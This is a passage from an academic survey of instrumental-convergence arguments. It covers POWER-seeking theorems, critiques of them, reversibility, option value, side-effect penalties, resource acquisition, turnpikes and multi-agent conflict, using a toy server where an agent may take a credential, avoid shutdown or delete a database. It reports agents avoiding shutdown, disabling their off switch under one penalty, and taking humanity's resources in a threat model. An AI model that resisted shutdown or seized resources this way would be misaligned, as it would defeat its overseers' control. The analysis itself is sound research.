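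Both kinds of goal treat the seven outcomes symmetrically, and distributions that meet Tarsney's conditions can come arbitrarily close to producing only one kind. Predicting which option the agent will probably choose therefore requires knowing something about how the goal's values are spread, not just that the goal is random.

Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. Tarsney concludes that the argument is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining such power than for one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out things it may want, such as a quiet life. Absolute power in his sense need not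 come at anyone's expense. For example, several friends ordering a pizza all have it if each would accept whatever another suggested.

### From useful to pursued

A preference for keeping options open is not enough to support arguments for catastrophic risk. Thorstad distinguishes between a means being useful and agents being likely to pursue it. He then adds *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue such means far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

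The theorems of Turner and colleagues support the inference that an agent will pursue what is useful to it, provided the agent is optimal and its reward function includes everything it cares about. They don't show how far the agent would go. In the server example, a perfectly patient agent loses nothing by taking the credential, so taking it doesn't show what the agent would give up to get it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but their theorems don't establish this. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown matters to the argument mainly when an agent is already doing something catastrophic, because it explains why people might be unable to stop the agent. That seems fair about catastrophe, although an agent that resists shutdown could also cause smaller harms.

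Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action promotes a goal only by comparison with a particular alternative, so the claim that a means is useful is incomplete without one. People often say that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, without saying more likely than what. If the comparison is with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, yet a job applicant may get the job only by not following up. In the server example, taking the credential is better than shutting down for six goals in seven if the agent is perfectly patient. But it is no better than visiting the workspace for any goal, because the agent can return from either.

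Extreme resources would be better than none for almost any goal, but agents will rarely have only those two options. It would be more alarming if extreme resources were also better than moderate ones for almost every goal. Sharadin denies that they are, since a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar for buying a stick of gum. Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources could always help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. Even when having vast resources would be better, trying to get them may be harder and riskier than trying to get a moderate amount.

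Sharadin reaches a similar conclusion from a different account of promotion, in which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal more closely. Counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but getting rich does not, because the count stays the same.

### Agents that do not optimize

Turner and Tadepalli address a different worry, that real systems rarely choose optimally, by replacing optimality with *retargetability*. A way of making decisions has parameters, such as a reward function. It is retargetable from shutdown to survival if, whenever its parameters make shutdown the more likely result, some rearrangement of them makes survival the more likely result. The counting argument then works much as before.

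An agent in the server example could settle in the state with the highest reward, settle in the state with the lowest reward, or pick at random among states with rewards of at least 0.5 (or among all seven if none qualifies). With random rewards, each method leads to D one time in seven. Competence makes no difference here because each method depends only on the rewards, and every state is equally likely to have any given reward. An agent with a built-in rule to shut down on request isn't retargetable, because when someone makes the request, it goes to D however the rewards are arranged.

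Turner has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and thinks the work on retargetability has a better chance of applying to real agents and training. Thorstad objects that this work still gives every rearrangement equal weight. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favor a crime without making him much more likely to commit one. An agent's likely behavior depends on which goals its upbringing or training could easily have produced.

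### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar add training to the model, as Thorstad describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). In their argument, an agent visits only some states during training. It learns a reward function that makes it behave optimally in those states, as judged by the true reward, but that could assign any reward to unvisited states. They assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function compatible with its training.

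The agent then enters a new state where it can shut down or move to other states, none of which it visited in training. Some of these are *recurrent*, meaning it can keep returning to them. The proof by swapping works here for a sufficiently patient agent, because exchanging the rewards of shutdown and a recurrent state doesn't change whether a reward function fits the training. If the agent could stay forever in any of three new states besides shutdown, shutdown would be best for at most about one compatible goal in four.

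Thorstad objects that the equal weighting implies that an agent trained not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. Current AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases, though not perfectly. An agent might learn to honor shutdown requests even in a situation it has never met. Thorstad also notes that Krakovna and Kramar don't argue that such situations are common or that the agent's behavior in them would be catastrophic.

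This is a strong objection to the calculated share, but it doesn't show that trained agents will accept shutdown. Generalization could also lead an agent to avoid shutdown, for example if it learned that stopping early usually reduced its reward. A reader of Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how likely actual training is to produce them, and that nobody has shown that this favors dangerous goals. Unlike counting rearrangements, experiments on trained agents can provide evidence about those weights.

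## Reversibility: what one-way actions do to later choices

In the server example, an agent that moves from H to service A can return to H in one step. If it uses the same credential to delete the database, it stays in C forever. Both moves start in the same state and take one step, so the branching factor at H does not distinguish them. The important difference is whether the agent can return, which people define in several ways.

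### What counts as getting back

Return is *exact* when the agent can get back to the same state it left. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) study this in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* for automated planning, where programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal. An action is reversible in a set of states if, for every state in the set where the agent can take it, some sequence of further actions leads back to that state. It is *uniformly* reversible if the same sequence works for all of them. Both definitions depend on what a state includes. The server's table leaves out its logs, but if every state recorded all earlier moves, the agent could never return to a state it had left.

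When actions have uncertain outcomes, an attempt to undo one may fail. Med, Chrpa and colleagues, in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, call an action *weakly* reversible if the agent has a chance of undoing it, and *strongly* reversible if the agent is certain to undo it eventually. In their example, someone airs a room by opening a window and a door. Closing the window may break it, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If only a draught can break the window, airing the room becomes strongly reversible, because the person can stop the draught by shutting the door first.

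An agent may also know that a way back exists without knowing which path it is. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes an agent with two equally likely maps. The upper path leads home on one map, and the lower path does on the other. The agent knows that it can get home, but no single plan is sure to take it there. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call a way of exploring *δ-safe* only if a single return plan for all the maps brings the agent home with probability at least δ when someone recalls the agent at a random moment.

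An agent cannot exactly undo some actions but can compensate for them, though doing so has drawbacks. For example, a refund returns the money but leaves two entries in the accounts, and a trader may have to pay to get out of a position. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which concerns language-model agents that receive new instructions partway through a task, separates these actions from those that can be undone exactly and those whose effects are permanent.

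Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, combine probability and delay in one number, the *reachability* of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = the highest average of γ_r^N that any policy achieves

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor for the journey. A journey that never reaches y counts as 0. When γ_r is 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y. When γ_r is 0.9, the reachability of S in the server example is 0.81 from A, which is two steps away, and 0 from C. A certain return in seven steps scores 0.48, about the same as a 53 percent chance of returning in one step. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out any reward the agent gives up on the way.

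### How much POWER a move can cost

Turner and colleagues prove that a short way back keeps POWER nearly level. Their Proposition 5.5 concerns two states, s and s′, each of which the agent can reach from the other in one step with certainty. If all rewards lie between b and c, then

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (1 − γ)(c − b)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the two states differ by at most 0.01.

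For the proof, suppose that s′ has less POWER than s. An agent in s′ can spend one step going to s. At worst that step earns the lowest reward, b, and from then on the agent has everything s offers. The detour has a weight of 1 − γ and the rest has a weight of γ, so

POWER(s′, γ) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ × POWER(s, γ)

Since POWER cannot exceed c, the shortfall is at most (1 − γ)(c − b). This bound holds for any distribution of goals with rewards in the given range, even one with a single goal.

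Repeating the argument extends the bound to longer routes back, with 1 − γ^k replacing 1 − γ when returning takes k steps that are certain to succeed. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 0.03 for three steps but 0.63 for a hundred. A very long route back may therefore be little better than no route, unless the discount factor is closer to 1.

By the same argument, if the agent can move from s to s′ with certainty, then s′ has at most (1 − γ)(c − b) more POWER than s, even if the agent cannot move back. This is because an agent in s can get everything s′ offers one step later. So a patient agent gains almost no POWER from any single move that is certain to succeed. It can lose a lot of POWER, but only if the way back is missing, uncertain or long.

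On the server, entering C or D lowers a perfectly patient agent's POWER by 3/8, from 7/8 to 1/2. Other one-way moves can reduce POWER much less. If the agent cannot move from H back to S, taking the credential lowers its POWER by only 3/40.

### Why caution requires uncertainty

An agent with a fixed, known goal in a predictable world still has no reason to avoid one-way actions as such. It can work out its whole plan at the start, and options the plan never uses add nothing to the plan's value. If it likes C best, it deletes the database, and losing the other six states doesn't make it worse off. If it likes A best, it doesn't settle in C, and it wouldn't even if C had an exit.

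Turner and colleagues mention a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase removes options, so they expect that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. "Tend" refers to the range of possible goals, so a robot that prefers shards will still break the vase. An observer who doesn't know the robot's goal may reasonably bet that the vase will survive, but that bet reflects the observer's uncertainty and doesn't imply that the robot is careful.

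An agent that is uncertain and expects to learn more has its own reason for caution. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate article by Claude Henry the same year developed this idea for decisions about natural land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model, in which an owner can permanently develop a piece of land now or later. The owner is unsure what the land will be worth if preserved but will find out before the second decision.

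Suppose that development pays 6, and that preservation will prove to be worth 10 or 0 with equal chance.

| Choice | If preservation proves worth 10 | If it proves worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Preserve for good | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8 |

An owner who must decide today should develop, because developing is worth 6 on average and not developing is worth 5. But waiting is worth 8. *Option value* is the average of the best outcome in each case, minus the best average outcome from deciding today, here 8 − 6 = 2. It is never negative, and Fisher points out that it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

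The advantage of waiting disappears if the owner learns nothing, because they will then develop later and get 6, the same as by developing now. Learning something that can't change the decision doesn't help either. If preservation could turn out to be worth only 5 or 0, the owner would develop either way. The OECD, an organization that advises governments on economic policy, therefore lists a chance to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

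In the same example, suppose the owner can restore developed land for a price k. An owner who develops now and then learns that preservation is worth 10 can restore the land and keep 10 − k. If k is at most 4, developing now is therefore worth 8 − k/2 on average. If restoration is free, the owner has no reason to wait. If it costs more than 4, the owner never restores the land, so development is effectively permanent.

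Waiting can be a mistake even when option value is positive. Suppose that developing now also brings in 3 during the first period. Developing now is then worth 9, while waiting is still worth 8 and the option value is still 2. Fisher treats option value as formally equivalent to the value of postponing an investment, as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define it. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. Option value is the value of learning for someone who has preserved the land, and the value of postponing is the net value of preserving it. The decision depends on the net value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some conclusions change if the owner can develop part of the land.

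POWER has the same form as option value because it averages the best result for each goal. Suppose a perfectly patient agent in H doesn't yet know its own goal. If it will find out, being in H is worth 7/8 to it, which is its POWER there. If it will never find out, every state is worth 1/2 to it, so it loses nothing by deleting the database. The difference, 3/8, is its option value, and it equals the POWER the agent would lose by moving to C. High POWER is therefore useful to an agent that will learn its goal later, and similarly to one that isn't sure whether its users still need the database but can ask them.

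### Agents that make mistakes

One-way actions also matter for agents that choose badly. In the server example, a perfectly patient agent with a random goal settles in C or D two times in seven. An agent that picks randomly among the permitted moves always ends up in C or D, after seven moves on average. It shuts itself down two times in three and deletes the database the rest of the time.

If an agent's probability of entering a trap is at least ε at every step, its chance of avoiding every trap for t steps is at most (1 − ε)^t. With a risk of 1 percent per step, that chance falls to about half after 69 steps and approaches zero over time. This is true for every goal, but it assumes that the agent never learns to remove the risk.

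*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested learning agents in simulated tasks with adjustable reversibility. In one task, an agent has to get past a region that pulls it inward more strongly than it can push. A matching version has the same rewards and a region of the same shape, but the pull is weak enough to escape. When agents had to learn without environment resets, almost all runs at the most irreversible setting ended with the agent stuck in the region, compared with none in the matching version.

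That zero is less informative than it looks, because the matching version has no trap where a run could end. A test with a robot arm is more informative. As the targets moved closer to the edge of a table, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 percent. Shaik and Venkataraman then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. The object left the table just as often, but the arm could always recover it. So the dynamics determined whether the same behavior had temporary or permanent results.

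The outcome still depended partly on the agent. One method that plans with a learned model of the world got stuck while exploring but eventually learned to cross the inward-pulling region fast enough to escape.

### Penalizing lost options

Designers can also make an agent careful by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever it reduces what is possible later. Krakovna and colleagues wanted an agent that walks around a vase but still breaks eggs to make an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, but a penalty can be set lower than the value of the meal and higher than the value of the few seconds saved by walking into the vase.

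The simplest penalty is 1 − R, where R is the reachability of some *baseline* state, such as the one in which the agent started. But this already reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose *relative reachability*, which looks at every state:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) × the sum over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

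Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline and n is the number of states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, and gains don't offset losses. Suppose the baseline is H and delay doesn't count. An agent that moves from H to C loses access to six of the seven states, so its penalty is 6/7, or 0.86. Moving from H to A has no penalty. If γ_r is 0.9, the penalty is 0.76 for moving to C and 0.076 for moving to A. The move to A now has a penalty because reaching most of the other states takes one more step from A than from H.

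In one experiment, an agent had to push a box out of its way. It could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route that left the box movable. The agent chose the corner under the simple penalty and the longer route under relative reachability.

The choice of baseline caused other problems. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent incurred a penalty if the sushi was eaten, even though it had not caused this, so it took the dish off the belt. An agent on a server with the same penalty would have the same reason to stop an administrator from retiring an old database.

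To avoid this, one can compare the current state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, so there is no penalty. But in another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase was broken in the baseline, and states with a broken vase are quicker to reach once the vase is broken. With γ_r at 0.99, the agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

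The *stepwise inaction* baseline is instead the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks after the agent puts it on a belt, the method also projects both the actual state and the baseline forward with the agent doing nothing.

| Baseline for relative reachability | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|
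| Starting state | Yes | No |
| Agent never acted | No | Yes, if delay counts |
| Agent skipped its latest action | No | No |

The third baseline avoids both failures but depends on inaction being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Penalizing an agent for lost reachability doesn't guarantee that it will accept shutdown either. In a further test with the second baseline, agents with this penalty disabled their off switch. Agents penalized for both losses and gains in reachability did not, but that penalty also discourages improvements.

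Relative reachability counts states, so it depends on how someone lists them. If the move from H to S is missing, an agent that takes the credential can no longer reach three of the seven states it could reach from S. The penalty is 3/7, or 0.43, if delay doesn't count. If the list has a separate shutdown state for each of the standby light's seven colors, the penalty rises to 9/13, or 0.69. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. This would help, but the penalty would then depend on people's values as well as the dynamics.

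### Finding out whether an action is reversible

All of this assumes that someone can tell which actions are reversible. With a table of seven states, they can find out by following the moves. Most planning problems describe the world with variables instead of a table, and fifty on/off variables already give more than a quadrillion states.

Morak and colleagues showed that deciding whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning itself. Any planning problem can be turned into a question about reversibility by adding an artificial state, an action from it to the problem's starting state, and an action back to it from any state that meets the goal. The action out of the artificial state is reversible exactly when some plan achieves the goal, so a general test for reversibility would solve every planning problem. Planning is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem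 a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Limiting the length of the return sequence doesn't remove the difficulty, because a reversible action needs a way back in every state under consideration, while a plan has to work from only one.

The exploring agent with two maps faces a related problem. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe way of exploring exists is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. They instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but it rules out some safe exploration.

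One easier case, studied in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021), is an action that one fixed sequence undoes in every state where the agent can take it. A search for such a sequence only needs to look at the variables in the action's own preconditions. Suppose a truck drives from A to B on a one-way road, and other roads lead from B to C and from C to A. Driving through C back to A always undoes the trip, whatever packages are on the truck. But if a truck can enter only a free location, the return also depends on whether C is free, so it is no longer guaranteed.

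Planners often write general rules, such as "drive truck t from x to y", and would like to check once, for all trucks and places, whether a rule's actions can be undone. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can do this for every rule and every logical condition on the states. If the set of objects is fixed, an algorithm exists but may need an exponential amount of memory. For software agents, people can avoid searching for a way to undo each tool call by declaring one in advance, as *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes.

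## Resources: when having more helps every goal, most goals or few

Money, computing time and access rights are resources because they let an agent bring about outcomes that it otherwise couldn't. The bound on POWER for one-way moves implies that a patient agent gains almost nothing by getting a resource now if it could get it just as surely later. We should therefore measure a resource's value by how much better off an agent is with it than it would be if it could never get the resource.

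### A free resource never hurts

If an agent with a resource can still carry out every plan it had without it, having the resource can't make the agent worse at achieving any goal. Tarsney's result about choices that limit later ones uses the same reasoning. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) apply it to resources in general. They consider resources never detrimental because resources can only add to an agent's freedom of action.

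The argument holds only if the agent gives up nothing for the resource and can ignore it. Many real resources can't be ignored. An idle server still needs security patches, and someone who holds a credential may come under suspicion after a break-in. In such cases the agent loses the option of having nothing to look after. The argument also requires the agent to choose well. The randomly moving agent described earlier deletes the database one time in three, which it couldn't do without access.

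Even when all the conditions hold, the resource may make no difference. Suppose the agent in the server example is perfectly patient, starts in S, and has a random goal and a budget of credits. The first credit opens the move from H to A, the second opens the move to B, and the third opens the move to C.

| Credits | States within reach | POWER | Goals that the last credit helps | Average gain from the last credit |
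|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4/5 | | |
| 1 | 5 | 5/6 | 1 in 5 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 6 | 6/7 | 1 in 6 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 7 | 7/8 | 1 in 7 | 0.018 |

The second credit helps only if B has the highest reward of the six states the agent can then reach, which is true for one goal in six. If the agent could spend its first credit on any move, the second and third would help no goal, since the agent only ever settles in one state.

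Suppose that each credit lowers the agent's reward by a small amount on every later step, since a one-time reduction would not affect a long-run average. If the reduction is 0.02 per step, someone who buys credits for an agent without knowing its goal should buy the second but not the third, because the third adds only 0.018 on average. An agent that knows its own goal should still buy the third if C's reward exceeds that of every other state by more than 0.02, which is true for about 12 percent of goals.

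When the third credit is free, having it hurts no goal, but at any price above zero, more than six goals in seven are better served by not buying it.

This result assumes that an agent can satisfy its goal by reaching a single state. If its reward instead grew with the number of services it ran, every extra credit would help it. The same goes for agents with open-ended goals like those Bostrom describes.

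### Taking from a region one doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked what an agent would do with a part of the world it had no preferences about. Their model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. A strategy is the full set of these divisions and actions, and it is *feasible* if the agent always has the resources its actions need. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the feasible strategy with the highest total value.

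Suppose an agent doesn't care what state a particular region is in. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions there that returns the resources it uses and yields some new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it. Their formal definition is stricter than this example, since it requires every action to return what it used, which excludes projects that use more than they return at first.

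Their first theorem is that if a cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves unused, then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region. The agent might not follow it, because another strategy may be equally good. The second theorem adds the condition that the new resources make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without any resources from the region. Every optimal strategy then takes something from the region, because a strategy that takes nothing does worse elsewhere and cannot make up for this inside the region, where all states are worth the same.

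The third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. The agent still takes resources from the region if the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

In their example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with 1s in some regions counting more than 1s in others.

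Suppose there are two regions of four cells each. The first contains four 0s, and the agent scores 1 point for every 1 there. If it can use only this region, it burns two cells to change the other two to 1s, and scores 2. If it can also burn the second region, which it doesn't care about, it changes all four cells in the first and scores 4.

Suppose instead that the second region starts with four 1s, each worth w. Burning them all still gives a score of 4, while leaving them alone gives 2 + 4w. The agent therefore burns the second region if w is less than 1/2 and spares it if w is greater. The third theorem gives the same threshold.

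Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that their agent never leaves a region alone, since it either strips it of resources or rearranges it. In my second case the agent does leave the region alone, but only because the region was already the way the agent wanted it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the model to people. An agent with no preferences about the part of the world where people live would take its resources unless doing so used more resources than it gained. They find that exception implausible for a planet with so much sunlight and biomass. Others had argued that such an agent would find far more energy in space, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that it could take both. They also respond to the suggestion that intelligent agents would find it useful to trade, saying that this agent would trade only as long as trading brought in more than taking by force.

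The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The agent values only final states, so it doesn't care how it reaches them. Its actions in one region affect the others only through its own resources, so nobody elsewhere retaliates. It finds the best feasible strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge is close to assuming that it knows everything. It also always has a use for more resources. If the first region had started with two 0s and two 1s, the agent would have needed only two of the second region's cells, and the theorems would not determine what happened to the rest. The result therefore needs substantial assumptions about both goals and the environment, and Tarsney considers results that need either kind to be only limited support for instrumental convergence.

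The third theorem does help locate the disagreement about catastrophic risk. Thorstad describes two ways an agent's goals could be bad enough to make it disempower humanity. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm. In *rapid swamping*, it may give the harm considerable weight but value what it could achieve elsewhere even more. In terms of the theorem, the region matters too little in the first case, and the gain elsewhere is too large in the second. Thorstad accepts that an AI system's goals will probably be wrong to some degree, but thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect errors large enough for either case.

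### Turnpikes

An agent that wants something in the distant future also has to decide what to hold until then. Suppose there are three assets. X grows by 10 percent a year, Y and Z grow by 5 percent, and exchanging one for another costs 20 percent of the amount exchanged. An agent starts with 100 units of Y and cares only about what it has at the end.

An agent that wants Y after 20 years ends up with 265 units if it keeps what it has, but 431 if it exchanges everything for X at once and changes back at the end. Agents that want Z or X should also hold X in the meantime. Halfway through, an observer couldn't tell the three agents apart from their holdings.

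Economists call such a path a *turnpike*, after a comparison that Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow made in 1958. On a long journey, it is worth making a detour to reach a fast road, whatever the start and destination, but on a short journey it may not be. In the example, the detour through X is worthwhile for an agent that wants Z if it has at least five years, and for one that wants Y if it has at least ten.

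An optimal plan spends at most nine years off the turnpike, however long the plan lasts. The agent loses about 4.5 percent of what it could have had for each year outside X, while the two exchanges together reduce it by 36 percent once. Ten years outside X would therefore lose more than the exchanges do. McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, used this kind of reasoning, known as the value-loss method, for growth models that change over time. The method finds prices at which every departure from the common path shows up as a loss. His proofs don't require the optimal path to keep the different kinds of capital in constant proportions.

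*Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) gives a similar general definition. For any chosen distance from the turnpike, there must be a limit on how long a path is farther away than that, and the limit must be the same for all horizons. In one of the paper's examples, someone with a fixed horizon keeps their wealth close to a constant level until shortly before the end, then spends it all.

In the example with three assets, the technology alone determines the turnpike because the agents care only about what they end up with. If they also cared about what happens along the way, their goals would help determine it. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove that for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the optimal path approaches a particular steady state exponentially fast and leaves it only near the end. That steady state depends on the costs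 at each moment, but not on the starting point or the destination.

Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives a version for MDPs. Suppose the agent discounts later rewards, and collects a known reward at each step and a final reward for the state in which it finishes. As long as enough steps remain, its best action would also be best if it went on forever. The final reward affects only the last part of the plan, although a larger one can make that part longer.

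In the server example, suppose an agent starts in S with 20 moves. It earns 1 for each step that ends in A, nothing for steps that end elsewhere, and a bonus of 10 for finishing in one particular state. Whichever state carries the bonus, even shutdown, the agent takes the credential, goes to A and stays there until three or fewer moves remain. But if it earned the step rewards in W instead, it would spend most of its time there and might never take the credential.

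The turnpike property can fail in several ways. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) notes that the agent must be able to get at least arbitrarily close to the turnpike. It must also be able to leave if its destination is elsewhere. If nobody could exchange X for anything else, only the agent that wanted X would hold it. For agents that don't discount, Piunovskiy proves the theorem under a further condition, which can fail when the system runs in cycles. There may also be several equally good paths, in which case the theorem doesn't determine which one an agent will take. In growth models where people discount the future heavily, the optimal path may never settle down.

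Turnpike theory gives a stronger form of instrumental convergence than counting goals does, because it covers every final target in a class and predicts what the agents will hold. But the class excludes agents that dislike holding X, and the theory doesn't cover whether agents would take X from someone else. Similar results exist for the portfolios of long-term investors.

### Rival and shared resources

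Whether one agent's gain is another's loss depends partly on the resource. An hour of processor time is *rival*, meaning that only one agent can use it, whereas any number of agents can use a published algorithm at once. Some resources are partly rival. Two agents can hold copies of the same deployment credential, but if one deletes a database they both work on, the other loses it too.

Even with rival resources, one agent's loss need not equal the other's gain. Suppose two agents work on separate copies of the server and have three credits between them. If one agent has all three, giving one to the other lowers its POWER by 0.018 and raises the other's by 0.033. The number of credits stays the same, but the agents' total POWER rises, assuming their rewards are comparable. *Zero Sum Is a Misnomer* makes the point that a transfer can be zero-sum in resources and far from zero-sum in utility.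 If the agents could copy credits, as is sometimes possible with software licenses but not with quotas on processor time, both could have a POWER of 7/8.

How much the agents' goals conflict also matters. *Game Theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility* reports a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only if another loses. It also reports a partial result in the opposite direction for games where all players receive the same payoff. Most situations lie between these extremes, and for them the post offers only the hypothesis that POWER becomes less scarce as goals become more aligned.

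### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, study two agents with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells. One represents a human and the other an AI that learns much faster. The human agent first learns the best policy for each of many random reward functions, while the AI agent moves at random. Harris and Suo then fix these policies, give the AI agent random reward functions of its own, and let it learn its best response to each policy.

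They define an agent's POWER much as for a single agent, but average over pairs of goals and let both agents follow the policies they have learned. The AI agent then follows the best policy available to it, but the human agent does not, because it cannot adapt once the AI agent stops moving at random.

Although the two agents' rewards were independent, their POWERs had a correlation of about −0.54 across all the states when the discount factor was 0.1, so states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. Harris and Suo call this *instrumental misalignment by default*. For example, the human agent had a POWER of 0.680 in one position when the AI agent stood in a corridor, but 0.653 when the AI agent stood at a junction, where it had more moves. In an earlier experiment on a three-by-three grid, the correlation between the agents' POWERs was about −0.5, and it disappeared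 only when their rewards had a correlation of about 0.2.

The agents in these runs could pass through each other and stand in the same cell, so this was not competition for space. They affected each other because each state included both agents' positions and had its own random reward. Whenever the AI agent moved, the human agent's rewards changed everywhere in the maze.

For short-sighted agents, this can produce the result without rivalry. Suppose the human agent has two moves and looks one step ahead. If the AI agent can't move, the human agent picks the better of two rewards and gets 0.67 on average. If the AI agent is equally likely to make either of two moves, each of the human agent's moves has an equal chance of leading to either of two rewards, and the better move gets only 0.62 on average. The human agent does worse because it can't tell what the AI agent will do, much as Gallow's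 Sia tends to avoid acts that leave more to chance. The AI agent doesn't have this problem because it has learned how the human agent moves.

Harris and Suo then made the cells a rival resource by forbidding agents to share one. The effect depended on how far ahead the agents looked.

| Discount factor | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
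| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The short-sighted agents' POWERs became less opposed. Each agent had fewer moves when the other stood next to it, so both did better with some distance between them. The far-sighted agents' POWERs became more opposed because of a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze. The AI agent had its highest POWER when the human agent was in that corridor and the AI agent was close enough to block the way out. The human agent had little POWER in those states. The AI agent's advantage appeared fairly abruptly as Harris and Suo raised the discount factor above about 0.9.

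The blocked corridor is better evidence of conflict over resources than the negative correlations in general, because one agent takes away the other's options. But the AI agent may value the blockade only because its random rewards depend on where the human agent is. An agent that cared only about its own position would have less reason to keep another agent in a corner that it didn't need itself. Harris and Suo describe their findings as anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study, and note that real rewards are sparser than the uniform ones they used.

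A different design could separate these effects. The gridworlds in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) contain an assistant, the user it helps, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward only for reaching their own goal cell, which then moves. So another agent's position affects the bystander's reward only if it helps or hinders the bystander in reaching that cell.

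## Chokepoints: states that many different plans must pass through

In Harris and Suo's maze, the AI agent did best when it could block the only way out of a dead-end corridor. The server example has a similar chokepoint at H. An agent that starts in S has to take the deployment credential, and so pass through H, before it can run service A, run service B or delete the database. This is true whatever the agent's goal is, even if it plans badly or moves at random.

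### Dominators

In graph theory, a state d *dominates* another state t if every path from the start to t passes through d. On the server, H dominates A, B and C. S dominates every other state, but only because every path begins there. When moves have uncertain results, a path can follow any result that has some chance of happening, so even a lucky agent can't reach t without passing through d.

Dominance depends on where the agent starts. If it starts in A, H dominates all five other states, because the only way out of A leads to H.

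If two states both dominate t, one of them also dominates the other. Each state except the start therefore has a single *immediate dominator*, the last state an agent must pass through before reaching it, and these links form a tree. On the server, S is the immediate dominator of W, H and D, and H is the immediate dominator of A, B and C. H's branch contains four of the seven states (H, A, B and C), so a perfectly patient agent takes the credential for four of the seven goals.

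### Computing dominators

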